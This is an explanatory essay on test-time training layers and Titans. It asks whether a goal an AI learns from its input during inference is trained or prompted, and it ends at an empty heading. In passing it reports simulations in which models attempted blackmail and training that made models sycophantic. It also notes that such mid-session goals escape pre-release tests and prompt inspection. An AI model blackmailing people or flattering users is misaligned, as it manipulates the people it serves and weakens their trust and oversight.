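# Test-time training layers and goals learned by gradient descent during inference

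## Prompted goals, trained goals and the case in between

Test-time training (TTT) layers are parts of a neural network that keep learning while the network is in use. Each layer contains a small model, and as the network reads its input, a learning step, often gradient descent, adjusts that small model to fit what the network has just read. Titans, a family of designs from Google Research, work similarly. Engineers developed both to help language models handle very long texts, not to give them goals, but the designs raise the question of how to classify a goal learned this way. A language model ordinarily gets a goal either from the training that produced it or from an instruction in its prompt. A goal it learns by training on its input fits neither description well, and few authors have discussed the question.

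### Weights, context and gradient descent

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe training as the gradual adjustment of these weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poorly the network does its task. For next-token prediction, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

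Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that reduces it most. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*. Given every word but the last, the model learns to assign a higher probability to "way". In the first phase, called pretraining, developers repeat such steps over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose. Developers train the model on sample conversations, have people rank its answers, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers people preferred more likely.

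After that the weights normally stay fixed. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "train then deploy" paradigm. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, or "test time". Each session has its own context, which is the instructions, documents and conversation that the model has as input. The model uses its context mainly through attention, a mechanism that lets the processing of each token use information from earlier ones. Attention changes the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while producing an answer, but not its weights.

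A model with frozen weights can still learn in a limited sense. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a user gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi before asking for Marie Curie's. Such examples often improve a model's answers, but the effect ends with the session.

### Three assistants that keep spending low

Suppose a company wants an assistant that books travel and orders supplies while keeping spending low. To make a fine-tuned assistant, developers collect thousands of purchasing decisions, reward the thrifty ones, and adjust the weights until the model economises without a reminder. A prompted assistant is much cheaper to make, because developers only need to write "keep spending low" at the top of a general-purpose model's prompt.

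An assistant prompted to save money and one fine-tuned to do so ordinarily behave the same way. Both pick the slower, cheaper train and ask for a second quote. If someone deletes the instruction from the prompt, the prompted assistant books whatever is convenient, while the fine-tuned assistant, which never had that instruction, keeps saving money.

Most people would say that thrift is the fine-tuned assistant's own goal and that the prompted assistant is only following instructions. Researchers draw a similar distinction. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, separate "intrinsic" values, which a model learned in training, from "prompted" values, which explicit instructions elicit, though they found that the two rely partly on the same internal mechanisms. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes the objectives of current language models as "re-instantiated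 from the latest prompt". Goldstein and Levinstein give the external origin of an agent's goals as one reason to hesitate to attribute desires to it, since the supposed desire depends on what the user wrote.

Some of this is correct. The fine-tuned assistant's thrift lasts from session to session, it resides in weights that every user shares, and nobody can remove it by editing a sentence. The point about external origin is weaker, because the developers chose thrift for the fine-tuned assistant just as deliberately as the company chose it for the prompted one. Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that is relevant to both assistants. He argues that a system has desires only if it uses its goals in practical reasoning and has acquired a coherent set of them through learning, and that most agents built on language models do not meet these conditions because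 designers specify their goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, uses the phrase "goals of their own" for AI agents in another sense. Its examples include simulations in which models attempted blackmail, which no human had trained or asked them to do. Neither budget assistant has a goal of its own in that sense, since somebody asked for thrift in both cases.

The prompted assistant may also have desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents which store sentences in memory, and whose behaviour depends directly on those sentences, have desires according to a wide range of philosophical accounts. The prompted goal also depends partly on training, because without fine-tuning to follow instructions, the model would treat "keep spending low" as more text to continue.

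A third assistant falls between these two. The closest existing model comes from *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) and was built for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each of its attention layers covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, and to compensate, the model trains on the text as it reads. After every thousand tokens or so, gradient descent changes some of the weights in the last quarter of the network's blocks, in the direction that would have predicted those tokens better. These weights are called fast weights, and in standard use they return to their starting values for each new text.

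Now suppose the company gives such a model a very long file containing a spending policy, ten years of invoices, and the minutes of meetings at which the cheaper bid won. Nobody has fine-tuned the model for thrift. The company then adds enough unrelated correspondence to push the file out of the attention window, and asks for a flight to Madrid without mentioning cost. The reading assistant books the cheap flight and continues to economise on later orders. If an engineer resets the fast weights just before the request, it books any suitable flight. Its thrift is a goal learned during inference, meaning a goal-like disposition that depends on fast weights changed by the current input.

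The reset matters to the example because a context can influence later behaviour in other ways. Stacked attention layers can relay information from one window to the next. A prompt can also act through the text already generated from it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes small models generating text freely from a prompt. By step 512, the prompt's details and genre could no longer be recovered from the text, but its language usually could, because each new token followed a passage already in that language. Similarly, an assistant that had made ten cheap bookings within its current window might make an eleventh by imitating its own recent output, even if the fast weights played no part.

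The reading assistant is a thought experiment, although its parts are real. Tandon and colleagues measured how well their model predicts text and did not test it for anything like thrift. Other results give reason for caution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, used gradient descent to write short contexts into the weights of ordinary models, then removed the contexts from the input. In one test the context was an unanswered question. The largest of three Qwen models answered none of these questions correctly when prompted to continue the conversation, and reached 21 per cent at best with special labels and prompts. Unlike Tandon and colleagues' model, these models had not been trained to use fast weights, so the result does not apply directly to that model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, tested an existing fast-weight method on a benchmark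 of long-term memory for chat assistants, and accuracy rose only from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent. Steady thrift is therefore an assumption of the example, and no one has yet shown it in a working system.

If the assumption holds, the case is hard to classify. It resembles the fine-tuned assistant because gradient descent has changed weights, and those weights now produce the behaviour without the text that shaped them. But the goal came from this session's input, as it did for the prompted assistant. The goal would have been different with another company's file, and the reset at the end of the session erases it.

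Researchers who work on test-time training (TTT) layers describe the fast weights sometimes as trained weights and sometimes as temporary state, closer to a prompt. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TTT layers, treats the fast weights as the layer's hidden state, meaning whatever a sequence model carries forward from the input it has read so far. The paper separates two kinds of learning. The inner loop changes the fast weights within one sequence, and the outer loop is the ordinary training, over many sequences, that sets everything else. The paper says that updating the hidden state is equivalent to training the small model, but in discussing the outer loop it calls the same weights "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) compares attention to short-term memory and its own test-time-trained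 module to long-term memory, which makes the module's contents sound lasting. Wang and colleagues speak of temporary changes that encode context, which makes them sound like a prompt in another format.

The classification also affects how people can detect a goal. Developers can test for a trained goal before they release a system, and a user can usually find a prompted goal by reading the prompt. A goal that forms in fast weights halfway through a document does not yet exist when developers run their tests. A user reading the prompt may also miss it if it comes from a pattern across hundreds of invoices that no single sentence states.

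### What counts as a goal

A definition of "goal" that already favours one side cannot settle any of this. Requiring goals to be permanent would mean the reading assistant has none, while counting any weight change that affects choices as a goal would mean it has one. A more neutral working definition is that a goal is a state that steers behaviour towards an outcome across varied circumstances.

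"State" here covers a pattern in the weights, a pattern of activations or a sentence in the context. The requirement that circumstances vary separates goals from habits. Suppose that an assistant always orders paper from the same discount shop. If the shop doubles its prices and the orders continue, the assistant has a habit of using that shop. If it switches to a cheaper seller, and elsewhere repairs a printer that would cost more to replace, then its different actions have low spending as their common outcome. An engineer can test the reading assistant in this way, even though its fast weights last for only one session, by saving a copy of them at the end of the file and giving that same copy hundreds of different requests.

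The working definition requires less than most accounts of desire. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom a desire is a readiness to act in ways that would generally produce the desired result if one's beliefs were true. Other theories add pleasure or judgements of value. The working definition requires none of these, including belief. It also applies to particular states rather than whole systems, which is useful because one system can contain several states that promote conflicting behaviour. In a grid-world experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the prompt set the agent's task, and the grid contained a key that affected the agent's behaviour even though there was no door for it to open. The paper tentatively suggests that the model had learned in training to associate keys with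 progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress this association.

### Which question is in dispute

Three questions about the reading assistant are easy to confuse: whether it has a goal, whether that is a trained goal, and whether it is the assistant's own.

The assistant might learn only information from the file, in which case there is no goal to classify. For example, it might correctly report that the company prefers to save money, but then book business class.

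Training is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal to be the system's own. On Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner report it, the fine-tuned assistant's thrift could be trained without being a desire of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a reply to sceptics that says every session with a language model creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session about chess creates an agent that wants to win at chess. On that view, the prompted assistant's thrift would be its own, even though nobody trained it to be thrifty.

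The dispute over fast weights is about whether the goal is trained, meaning that the system pursues it because of how training shaped the system. This question arises only if there is a goal at all. Whether the goal is the system's own matters only when someone's reason for calling it trained depends on a theory of what it takes to want something.

There are four main views on what makes a goal trained rather than prompted. The first is that a goal is trained if gradient descent or a similar procedure wrote it into weights, which would make the reading assistant's thrift a trained goal. The second is that only goals the system acquired before anyone put it to use are trained, so the thrift would belong with prompted goals. The third is that a goal is trained only if it arose because the system's actions succeeded or failed, which would exclude the thrift because the reading assistant only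 learned to predict a file. The fourth is that there is no sharp line, and a goal is more or less trained depending on such things as how long it lasts and how hard it is to remove. Hardly anyone has defended these views with fast weights in mind, and they are mostly reconstructed from what philosophers and engineers have written about learning or desire in general.

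## How test-time training layers and Titans learn while they run

Each of the four views depends on which rule changes the fast weights, which error that rule reduces, when it runs, or how long its results last. These details are easiest to see in the TTT layer of Sun and colleagues, because its small model can be a single matrix and its learning rule is one step of ordinary gradient descent. Titans refine the same idea in several ways.

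### The TTT layer, token by token

A TTT layer does the job that attention does in an ordinary language model. For token number t, it receives a vector x_t, a list of numbers computed by earlier parts of the network, and returns an output vector z_t that takes earlier tokens into account. Attention keeps an entry for every earlier token and goes through all of them each time, so each new token takes more computation than the last. Recurrent networks avoid this growth by carrying forward a hidden state of fixed size, but they must compress the whole text into it. Sun and colleagues observed that training also compresses text, since a language model's weights hold much of the content of its training data. They therefore made the hidden state a small model f with weights W, and used the text as its training set.

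The layer multiplies each x_t by three matrices, θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q, to get three shorter vectors: a key, a value and a query. The small model has to produce the value when it receives the key. Its loss is the squared distance between its output and the correct value:

ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖²

The layer then takes one step of gradient descent:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

Here ∇ℓ, the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Finally, the updated small model receives the query, and its response is the layer's output:

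z_t = f(θ_Q x_t; W_t)

Because the query and the key come from different matrices, the layer can look up something other than what it has just stored.

NVIDIA calls this variant key-value binding in a short introduction to the subject. Its inner loss measures only how badly the small model matches values to keys, whereas end-to-end test-time training, the kind in the reading assistant, uses the error in predicting the next token. If the text is a file of invoices, the key-value loss doesn't measure money saved or whether an earlier purchase turned out well.

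Sun and colleagues checked that the inner updates reduce the inner loss, which they averaged over test sequences of 2,048 tokens in a network with 125 million parameters. One gradient step reduced the loss on the token that had just arrived, and weights from late in a sequence fitted new tokens better than the starting weights did, though the loss never reached zero.

### Three writes to one weight

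A small calculation shows what such a state holds. Suppose the small model is linear, so that f multiplies its input by W, a row of two weights that start at 0. The key is (1, 0), the value is a single number, and the step size is 0.25. For this key, the small model's output is its first weight. The gradient for that weight is twice the error, because differentiating the squared error gives a factor of 2.

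| Exposure | Value | Output before the step | Gradient | First weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.75 | 3.5 | −0.125 |

Two steps on the value 1 move the weight three quarters of the way to a perfect answer, and one step on −1 then moves it below zero. With these settings, each step keeps half of the old weight and adds half of the new value, so the final weight is one eighth of the first value plus one quarter of the second plus one half of the third, or 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.125.

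The earlier values still affect the weight, which would be −0.5 without them. But nobody could recover them from −0.125 alone, because a single update on the value −0.25 would have produced the same weight. The state is a running blend in which recent values count most, so the order of the values matters. If the −1 had come before the two 1s, the weight would have ended at 0.625.

The second weight stays at 0 because the key has a 0 in that position. A write with key (0, 1) would change only the second weight and leave the value stored under (1, 0) intact, but overlapping keys interfere with each other. Suppose that after the second exposure, with the weights at (0.75, 0), a token arrives with key (0.6, 0.8) and value −1. The step moves the weights to (0.315, −0.58), so the output for key (1, 0) falls from 0.75 to 0.315 even though that key did not appear again.

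A goal stored in such a state would face the same hazards. If 1 stood for choosing the cheaper bid and −1 for choosing the more expensive one, two cheaper choices and one more expensive choice would leave the state leaning slightly towards the more expensive bid. A pattern in ten years of invoices can survive only if the layer assigns keys and step sizes better than this toy example does, and that depends on the outer loop.

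### What the outer loop sets

The inner loop changes only W. The outer loop determines how W changes by setting the matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q, the starting weights W_0, the step size, and all the other weights in the network. Sun and colleagues make the step size a function of the token, η(x) = η_base σ(θ_lr · x), where θ_lr is a learned vector, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and η_base is 1 for the linear version of the layer. Training therefore determines how strongly each kind of token affects W. In the example, a step size of 0.01 for the third token would have left the weight at 0.715 instead of −0.125.

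To learn these settings, the outer loop must compute how changing them would have altered the predictions. The network processes a whole training sequence, including the inner updates, and developers then compute the ordinary next-token loss. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight affected the loss, works backward from the loss through the layer's outputs, the fast weights, and every inner update that produced those weights. Since each inner update contains a gradient, this requires taking gradients of gradients.

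In the example, after one write starting from 0, the output for the key (1, 0) is 2ηv, where v is the value. With η = 0.25 and v = 1, the output is 0.5, and raising η to 0.26 makes it 0.52. If an output closer to 1 would have improved the network's prediction of the next word, the outer loop raises η slightly. It can adjust θ_V in the same way, because v = θ_V x.

The outer loop therefore reduces the next-token loss, which shapes how the inner loop learns, while the inner loop reduces the key-value loss, which governs each write to its weights. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the weights set by the outer loop "slow parameters". They stay fixed after training, while the inner updates continue.

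Sun and colleagues place the inner loop "one level below" regular training. Regular training uses a large collection of sequences as its data, while the inner loop trains on the tokens of a single sequence. Any goal that the inner loop picks up from a file thus comes from both the file and a learning procedure shaped by training on many other texts.

### Mini-batches of 16 tokens

The update rule as written is slow because each step needs the weights from the previous step, so a processor that could do thousands of calculations at once has to process tokens one at a time. Sun and colleagues therefore grouped tokens into mini-batches of 16. The layer computes the gradient for every token in a mini-batch using the weights from the end of the previous mini-batch, so it can compute all 16 gradients together. It then adds up the steps in order, so each token's output still reflects the tokens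 before it.

This changes what the layer learns. If the three exposures in the example fall into one mini-batch, all three gradients are computed at the starting weight of 0, giving −2, −2 and 2. The weight moves to 0.5, then to 1, then back to 0.5. The third step is smaller than before because its gradient doesn't depend on what the first two steps stored. The order of the three tokens also no longer affects the final weight.

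Smaller mini-batches gave better predictions and larger ones ran faster, up to a point. Sun and colleagues measured prediction quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In a model with 125 million parameters, replacing one batch of 2,048 tokens with mini-batches of 16 reduced perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single design choice. Learning the step size lowered it further, to 11.99. Learned starting weights did not help by themselves (perplexity rose from 15.23 to 15.27), but training with the later additions was unstable without them.

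### The same layer under another name

With a linear small model, a squared loss and mini-batches of one token, the TTT layer is the same as DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that researchers usually describe without mentioning training. Behrouz and colleagues give the derivation. They put a factor of ½ in front of the squared loss, which cancels the 2 in the gradient, and the gradient step then becomes:

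W_t = W_(t−1)(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

Here k is the key, v is the value and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term removes part of what the state currently returns for this key, and the second adds part of the new value. Because of the ½, a step size of 0.5 in this formula matches 0.25 in the example, and both give half of the old weight plus half of the new value. Sun and colleagues note that the match is exact only without two additions that their linear version uses for stability: a normalisation step and a connection that adds the small model's input to its output.

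Behrouz and colleagues trace this rule to the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. The layer can be written as gradient descent on a loss or as a fixed formula for updating a matrix. Both give the same results, so a view that gives special weight to gradient descent has to treat the two descriptions alike. A related choice of settings turns the layer into linear attention, a simplified form of attention.

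### First results

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of the layer. The small model is one matrix in TTT-Linear and a two-layer network in TTT-MLP. They trained language models with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with a transformer (the standard architecture built on attention) and with Mamba, a leading recurrent network of the time.

On texts of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer performed about equally. At 8,000 tokens both TTT versions predicted text better than Mamba, and they kept that lead on books cut to 32,000 tokens. Mamba stopped benefiting from additional text after about 16,000 tokens, while the TTT models and the transformer continued to improve. This was good evidence that weights can hold more usable information than Mamba's hidden state. TTT-MLP made the best use of long texts but ran slowly, and the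 researchers left open whether its benefits would justify the time. These tests measured only prediction, so they show that the layers retained something useful about the text, but not what kind of information it was.

### Titans

The memory module in Titans also learns to produce values from keys by gradient descent on a squared loss. Behrouz and colleagues note that people remember events better when the events violate their expectations, and they use the gradient to measure surprise. (They describe it as the gradient with respect to the input, but their equations take it with respect to the memory's weights.) By this measure, the contradiction in the worked example was the most surprising event, with a gradient of size 3.5, compared with 2 when the value was first seen and 1 when it was repeated.

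Titans add two terms to the update. With the letters changed to match the TTT equations, the rule is:

S_t = β_t S_(t−1) − η_t∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

W_t = (1 − α_t)W_(t−1) + S_t

S_t combines the current token's surprise with a fraction β_t of the earlier surprise. In optimisation, this is called momentum. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the gradient can shrink to nearly zero soon after a surprising moment, and the memory would then miss important details that follow. If β is 0.5 and there is no decay, the weight in the example moves to 0.5, then 1, then 0.25. The contradiction no longer pushes the weight below zero, because part of the earlier push towards 1 still applies.

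The number α_t sets how much of the memory decays at each token. A constant decay of 1 per cent would leave less than a hundredth of one per cent of a stored pattern after 1,000 tokens, while a decay of 0.1 per cent would leave about 37 per cent. Titans instead computes α_t, β_t and η_t from each token, using functions learned in the outer loop. Decay can fall almost to zero, or rise to one and clear the memory. If the reading assistant used Titans, whether it stayed thrifty through a long stretch of unrelated correspondence would depend on how earlier training had shaped these functions. TTT layers have no such decay, but new writes can still displace old ones, as the example shows.

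Titans also contain what Behrouz and colleagues call persistent memory, a set of vectors placed in front of every input. These vectors are learned in ordinary training and stay the same at test time, whatever the text. They are meant to hold knowledge of how to do a task, while the module that the inner loop updates holds what the current text contains. Nothing enforces that division, since the updated module will store any regularity that its keys and values capture.

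There are three ways of joining the module to attention:

- In memory as a context, the model divides the text into segments and uses each new segment as a query to the memory. It places the retrieved vectors, together with the persistent ones, in front of the segment, and attention processes everything together. The result then updates the memory.
- In memory as a gate, attention over a sliding window and the memory module both work on the input side by side, and a gate combines their outputs.
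- In memory as a layer, the memory module processes the input first and passes its output on to attention.

Whether Titans uses its memory as a context or as a gate affects how a learned disposition would reach the rest of the network. As a context, what the fast weights have stored enters attention as extra vectors alongside the current text, much as a prompt does. With a gate, it changes the block's output directly, without passing through that block's attention.

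Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million parameters. At the largest size, the context and gate versions both averaged 52.5 per cent on commonsense tests, compared with 48.6 per cent for a transformer. The differences were much larger in retrieval tests, where a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. In the hardest of three such tests, with 16,000 tokens, the context version scored 95.2 per cent, while a TTT layer, DeltaNet and a newer version of Mamba all scored zero.

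"Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" also reports results with parts of the memory module removed one at a time. Removing decay hurt text prediction most, raising perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0, and removing momentum hurt it almost as much. Removing persistent memory raised perplexity only to 27.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from the parts that manage what the module learns from the text.

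### What a reimplementation confirmed

Behrouz and colleagues had not released their code for Titans when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from its published description in *Titans Revisited*. The description did not specify several details, including whether the model should make predictions from every segment or only the last, and how many attention layers it used. Di Nepi and colleagues tried different interpretations, mainly with the memory-as-context version. Their tests were small, using sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, typically split into segments of 32 to 128 tokens.

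Experiments confirmed that the memory module helps. In a film recommendation task, a score for how high the model ranked the correct film rose from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44 with memory. On a test of filling in missing words, removing the memory reduced accuracy from 5.5 to 5.2 per cent. Persistent memory made little difference on the word test, which agrees with the original ablation.

Di Nepi and colleagues did not confirm that Titans regularly outperform established models. Their rebuilt version was slightly behind the specialised recommendation model (0.437 against 0.445) and roughly level with the comparison model at predicting missing words. In forecasting, the memory module alone beat two other models, but its error was 0.487 on a dataset where Behrouz and colleagues had reported 0.420. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the short segments and a lack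 of tuning. Titans were built for texts thousands of times longer, so these results provide little evidence about their performance at full length.

In another test, Di Nepi and colleagues froze the whole network except the memory's weights, which continued to learn from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes they slowly got worse. One explanation they offer is that the frozen parts kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed in ways those parts couldn't use. The memory did help when the model read one text once, which differs from making repeated passes over a collection. But the result suggests that changing fast weights is not enough to change behaviour usefully, because the rest of the network has to be able to use what they contain.

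### Larger chunks and shared memories

Much of the work since then has tried to make these layers run efficiently. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that mini-batches of around 16 tokens often use less than 5 per cent of a processor's arithmetic capacity. LaCT, a method for large-chunk training, instead makes one update for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Tokens then can't affect later tokens in the same chunk through the fast weights, so designers add sliding-window attention to carry information between them. Large chunks also lose some information about token order, as the mini-batch example showed. The 2026 paper's method recovers some of it by applying momentum and decay token by token, though it still computes all gradients at the weights from the start of the chunk. The paper's models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, found a hidden passkey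 more than 90 per cent of the time in texts eight times longer than those used in training.

In earlier designs, each layer had its own fast weights. Cai and colleagues instead had all layers read and write one common set, so something a late layer writes while processing one chunk can influence an early layer during the next. In language models with 124 million and 760 million parameters, this shared memory matched or slightly beat full attention at predicting text. At 760 million parameters, however, it scored 27.9 per cent on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts, against 34.2 per cent for full attention.

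They also measured how much the smaller model relied on its fast weights by freezing them. The loss rose by about 0.008, so the probability the model gave the actual next token fell by about 0.8 per cent on average, in relative terms. Most of the model's predictive performance evidently came from attention over the most recent 4,096 tokens. An average over all tokens can hide a few cases in which the fast weights matter a great deal, but the small increase is a reason not to assume that whatever a model does after reading a long file comes from its fast weights.

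Other researchers have kept the inner rule and changed the outer loop. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions about earlier text in a late stage of training, so that the slow parameters learn to form memories that will be useful later. This lets developers influence what a model learns from documents they have never seen.

### In-place variants in late 2026

The layers described so far generally require training a new model from the start. In-place methods avoid this by turning existing weights into fast weights. Feng and colleagues chose the last matrix in each of several MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately between rounds of attention. These matrices already hold knowledge from pretraining. The method updates them while the model reads and resets them to their pretrained values at the end of each document.

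Their inner rule differs from Sun and colleagues' in two ways. First, the value comes from upcoming tokens in the same chunk instead of the current one, so the fast weights store what tends to follow each token. Second, the loss is the negative inner product of output and value, which falls whenever the output moves further in the value's direction. Its gradient contains no error term, so each gradient step accumulates values instead of correcting a mistake. Applied to the worked example, the rule would add 0.25 for each exposure to 1 and subtract 0.25 for the exposure to −1, giving weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Ten exposures to the value 1 would bring the weight to 2.5, whereas the squared loss would have kept it just below 1.

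Feng and colleagues trained an existing 4-billion-parameter model on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the in-place method. On RULER, the version with the method scored 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens of context and 77.0 at 128,000, compared with 74.3 and 74.8 for the version without it. At 4,000 tokens it scored half a point lower. Models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters gained 2 to 3 points at 64,000 tokens. Fast weights therefore no longer require a special architecture, although the network still needs outer-loop training before it can use them.

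Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, changed the value again, deriving it from the network's own internal representation at the next position. Across four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, their method raised RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points over the released versions. In the same comparison, with equal data and computing power, Feng and colleagues' method brought no improvement over the released models. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because Feng and colleagues had compared their method with a model that received the same additional training, but the benefit clearly depends on the training recipe.

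Ouyang and colleagues' method changes the fast weights during both additional training and inference, but it uses gradient descent only during training, which matters for classification. When the finished model receives a prompt, it solves a regression problem over as many as 8,192 of the prompt's tokens in a single calculation, adds the solution to the weights, writes its answer, and restores the original weights.

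Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about long, mixed files. They had found that Feng and colleagues' method gave almost no benefit on a memory test for chat assistants, and they suspected that the method writes every chunk with equal strength, so irrelevant material drowns out the relevant part. They checked this using the test's labels, which show where each answer lies. Writing the relevant chunks more strongly raised accuracy from 33.6 to 37.8 per cent, and writing the irrelevant ones more strongly lowered it from 34.8 to 29.6 per cent.

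Their remedy scales each write by its relevance to the user's question. They estimate relevance from the probability that the model's internal state in that chunk assigns to the question's words. This consistently improved accuracy on two benchmarks, but it could make the reading assistant less accurate. If the user asks for a flight to Madrid without mentioning cost, the spending policy and the old invoices might get a low relevance score, and the method would then write them only weakly into the fast weights.

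## The view that the learning rule makes a goal trained

Sun and colleagues treat each update of a TTT layer's hidden state as a step in training the small model inside the layer. This is correct as a description of the computation, but it implies nothing about a system's goals. The conclusion that the reading assistant's thrift is a trained goal requires another premise, that whether a goal is trained depends only on the kind of operation that produced it. Sun and colleagues do not claim this, so the argument for the view is a reconstruction.

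The view needs more than the word "training" to support it. Sun and colleagues also define a broader class of learners, each with one procedure for training and another for predicting, and they prove that ordinary self-attention belongs to this class. Its "training" consists of adding each new token to a list. If that were enough to make a goal trained, every prompt would train every transformer, and no goal would be merely prompted. The view therefore has to require gradient descent, or something close to it.

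### The same-operation argument

The argument starts from an undisputed case. If developers fine-tune a model on the company's spending file before releasing it, and the model then economises without a reminder, its thrift is a trained disposition. One file may be enough to produce this, because fine-tuning can work with very little text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models that became sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree with the user) after ten passes over about 20 examples. Researchers assembled those examples to produce sycophancy, whereas old invoices show thrift only indirectly, so the company's file might have to be much longer.

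An inner loop can apply the same kind of operation to the same file. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a model can train on a prompt in the same way as on pretraining data, because each token is the correct continuation of the tokens before it. Tandon and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple network, a transformer without attention, whose only input is the current word. Before predicting the third word of a text, the network predicts the second from the first and takes a gradient step on its error. Its weights then hold information about the first word, which it could not otherwise retain.

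Dynamic evaluation, an older method, is even closer to ordinary fine-tuning. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) kept training conventional language models while testing them on a sequence of 100 books, using the same optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining and fine-tuning. In a typical run, the average loss per token fell from 2.26 with frozen weights to 2.23 with continuous training, and to 2.20 when the researchers reset the weights at the start of each book. The learning rates were lower than in fine-tuning, and the text arrived in order instead of in random samples, but fine-tuning runs can also differ from each other in their settings and still count as training.

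The remaining step is that the date of an operation does not change its result. Suppose engineers run the inner loop over the spending file on one copy of the reading assistant's model, save the changed weights and release that version as a product. Later, a customer gives the same file to a second copy that is identical to the first before its update. Both copies start from the same weights and process the same tokens in the same order with the same step sizes, so they end with the same weights, apart from rounding errors, and book the same flight to Madrid. If the first copy has a trained goal, it is hard to see how the second could lack one.

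An opponent can reply that "trained" describes a history, and that two things with the same make-up can have different histories. A banknote that a mint worker prints after hours on the official plates is a forgery, even if it is physically perfect. But a law governs who may print money and when, and the opponent still has to identify something that makes it matter in the same way when a goal was learned.

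### How a prompt differs

An instruction in a prompt, such as "keep spending low", does not change the weights. It affects each new token through attention to what the model stored about those words, so deleting them removes the effect. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses this fact to measure the value of part of a context by deleting that part, running the model again, and measuring the change in its predictions. By the time the reading assistant books its flight, however, the file has already left the attention window. Deleting the file then would change nothing, because its effect is in the weights.

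Some evidence also suggests that the inner loop does more than replace attention. Tandon and colleagues tried their method on texts short enough for attention to cover completely, and the gradient steps still lowered the loss by 0.018, equivalent to a relative increase of about 1.8 per cent in the probability of the actual next token. The effect is small, and an outer loop had prepared the network for such steps. For models without that preparation, *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that the gain from gradient steps at inference depends on the attention architecture.

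Rannen-Triki and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same kind of learning. They write that the distinction between in-context learning and fine-tuning "blurs", since both make a model's output depend on tokens it has already seen. *When Thoughts Become Memory* likewise scores both contexts and weight changes by the number of bits each saves in predicting the answers to new questions. Someone who holds that the learning rule matters can accept all of this and still maintain that only the weight change counts as learning, even though a context can produce the same output.

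### What follows for the reading assistant

On this view, the reading assistant's thrift is a trained goal for as long as the changed fast weights are in place, however briefly. Resetting them at the end of the session removes a trained goal, much as restoring last month's weights would remove the fine-tuned assistant's thrift. If a hundred companies each upload a different file to the same model, the result is a hundred differently trained assistants, each of which lasts until its session ends.

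The view also has less comfortable consequences. While the file is still inside the attention window, the assistant's thrift can come from the text and the fast weights together, so the same goal is both prompted and trained. A prompted goal can also become a trained one without anyone deciding to train it. In Tandon and colleagues' design, the model takes a gradient step after about every thousand tokens. If a user types "keep spending low" and carries on talking, the instruction at first acts only through attention. A few pages later it has contributed to a weight update, and if that update is enough to sustain the thrift, the goal counts as trained.

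The model also takes a gradient step on its own output once the tokens it has generated fill a batch, so an assistant that writes long explanations of its cheap bookings is partly training itself.

### Released models that update at every token

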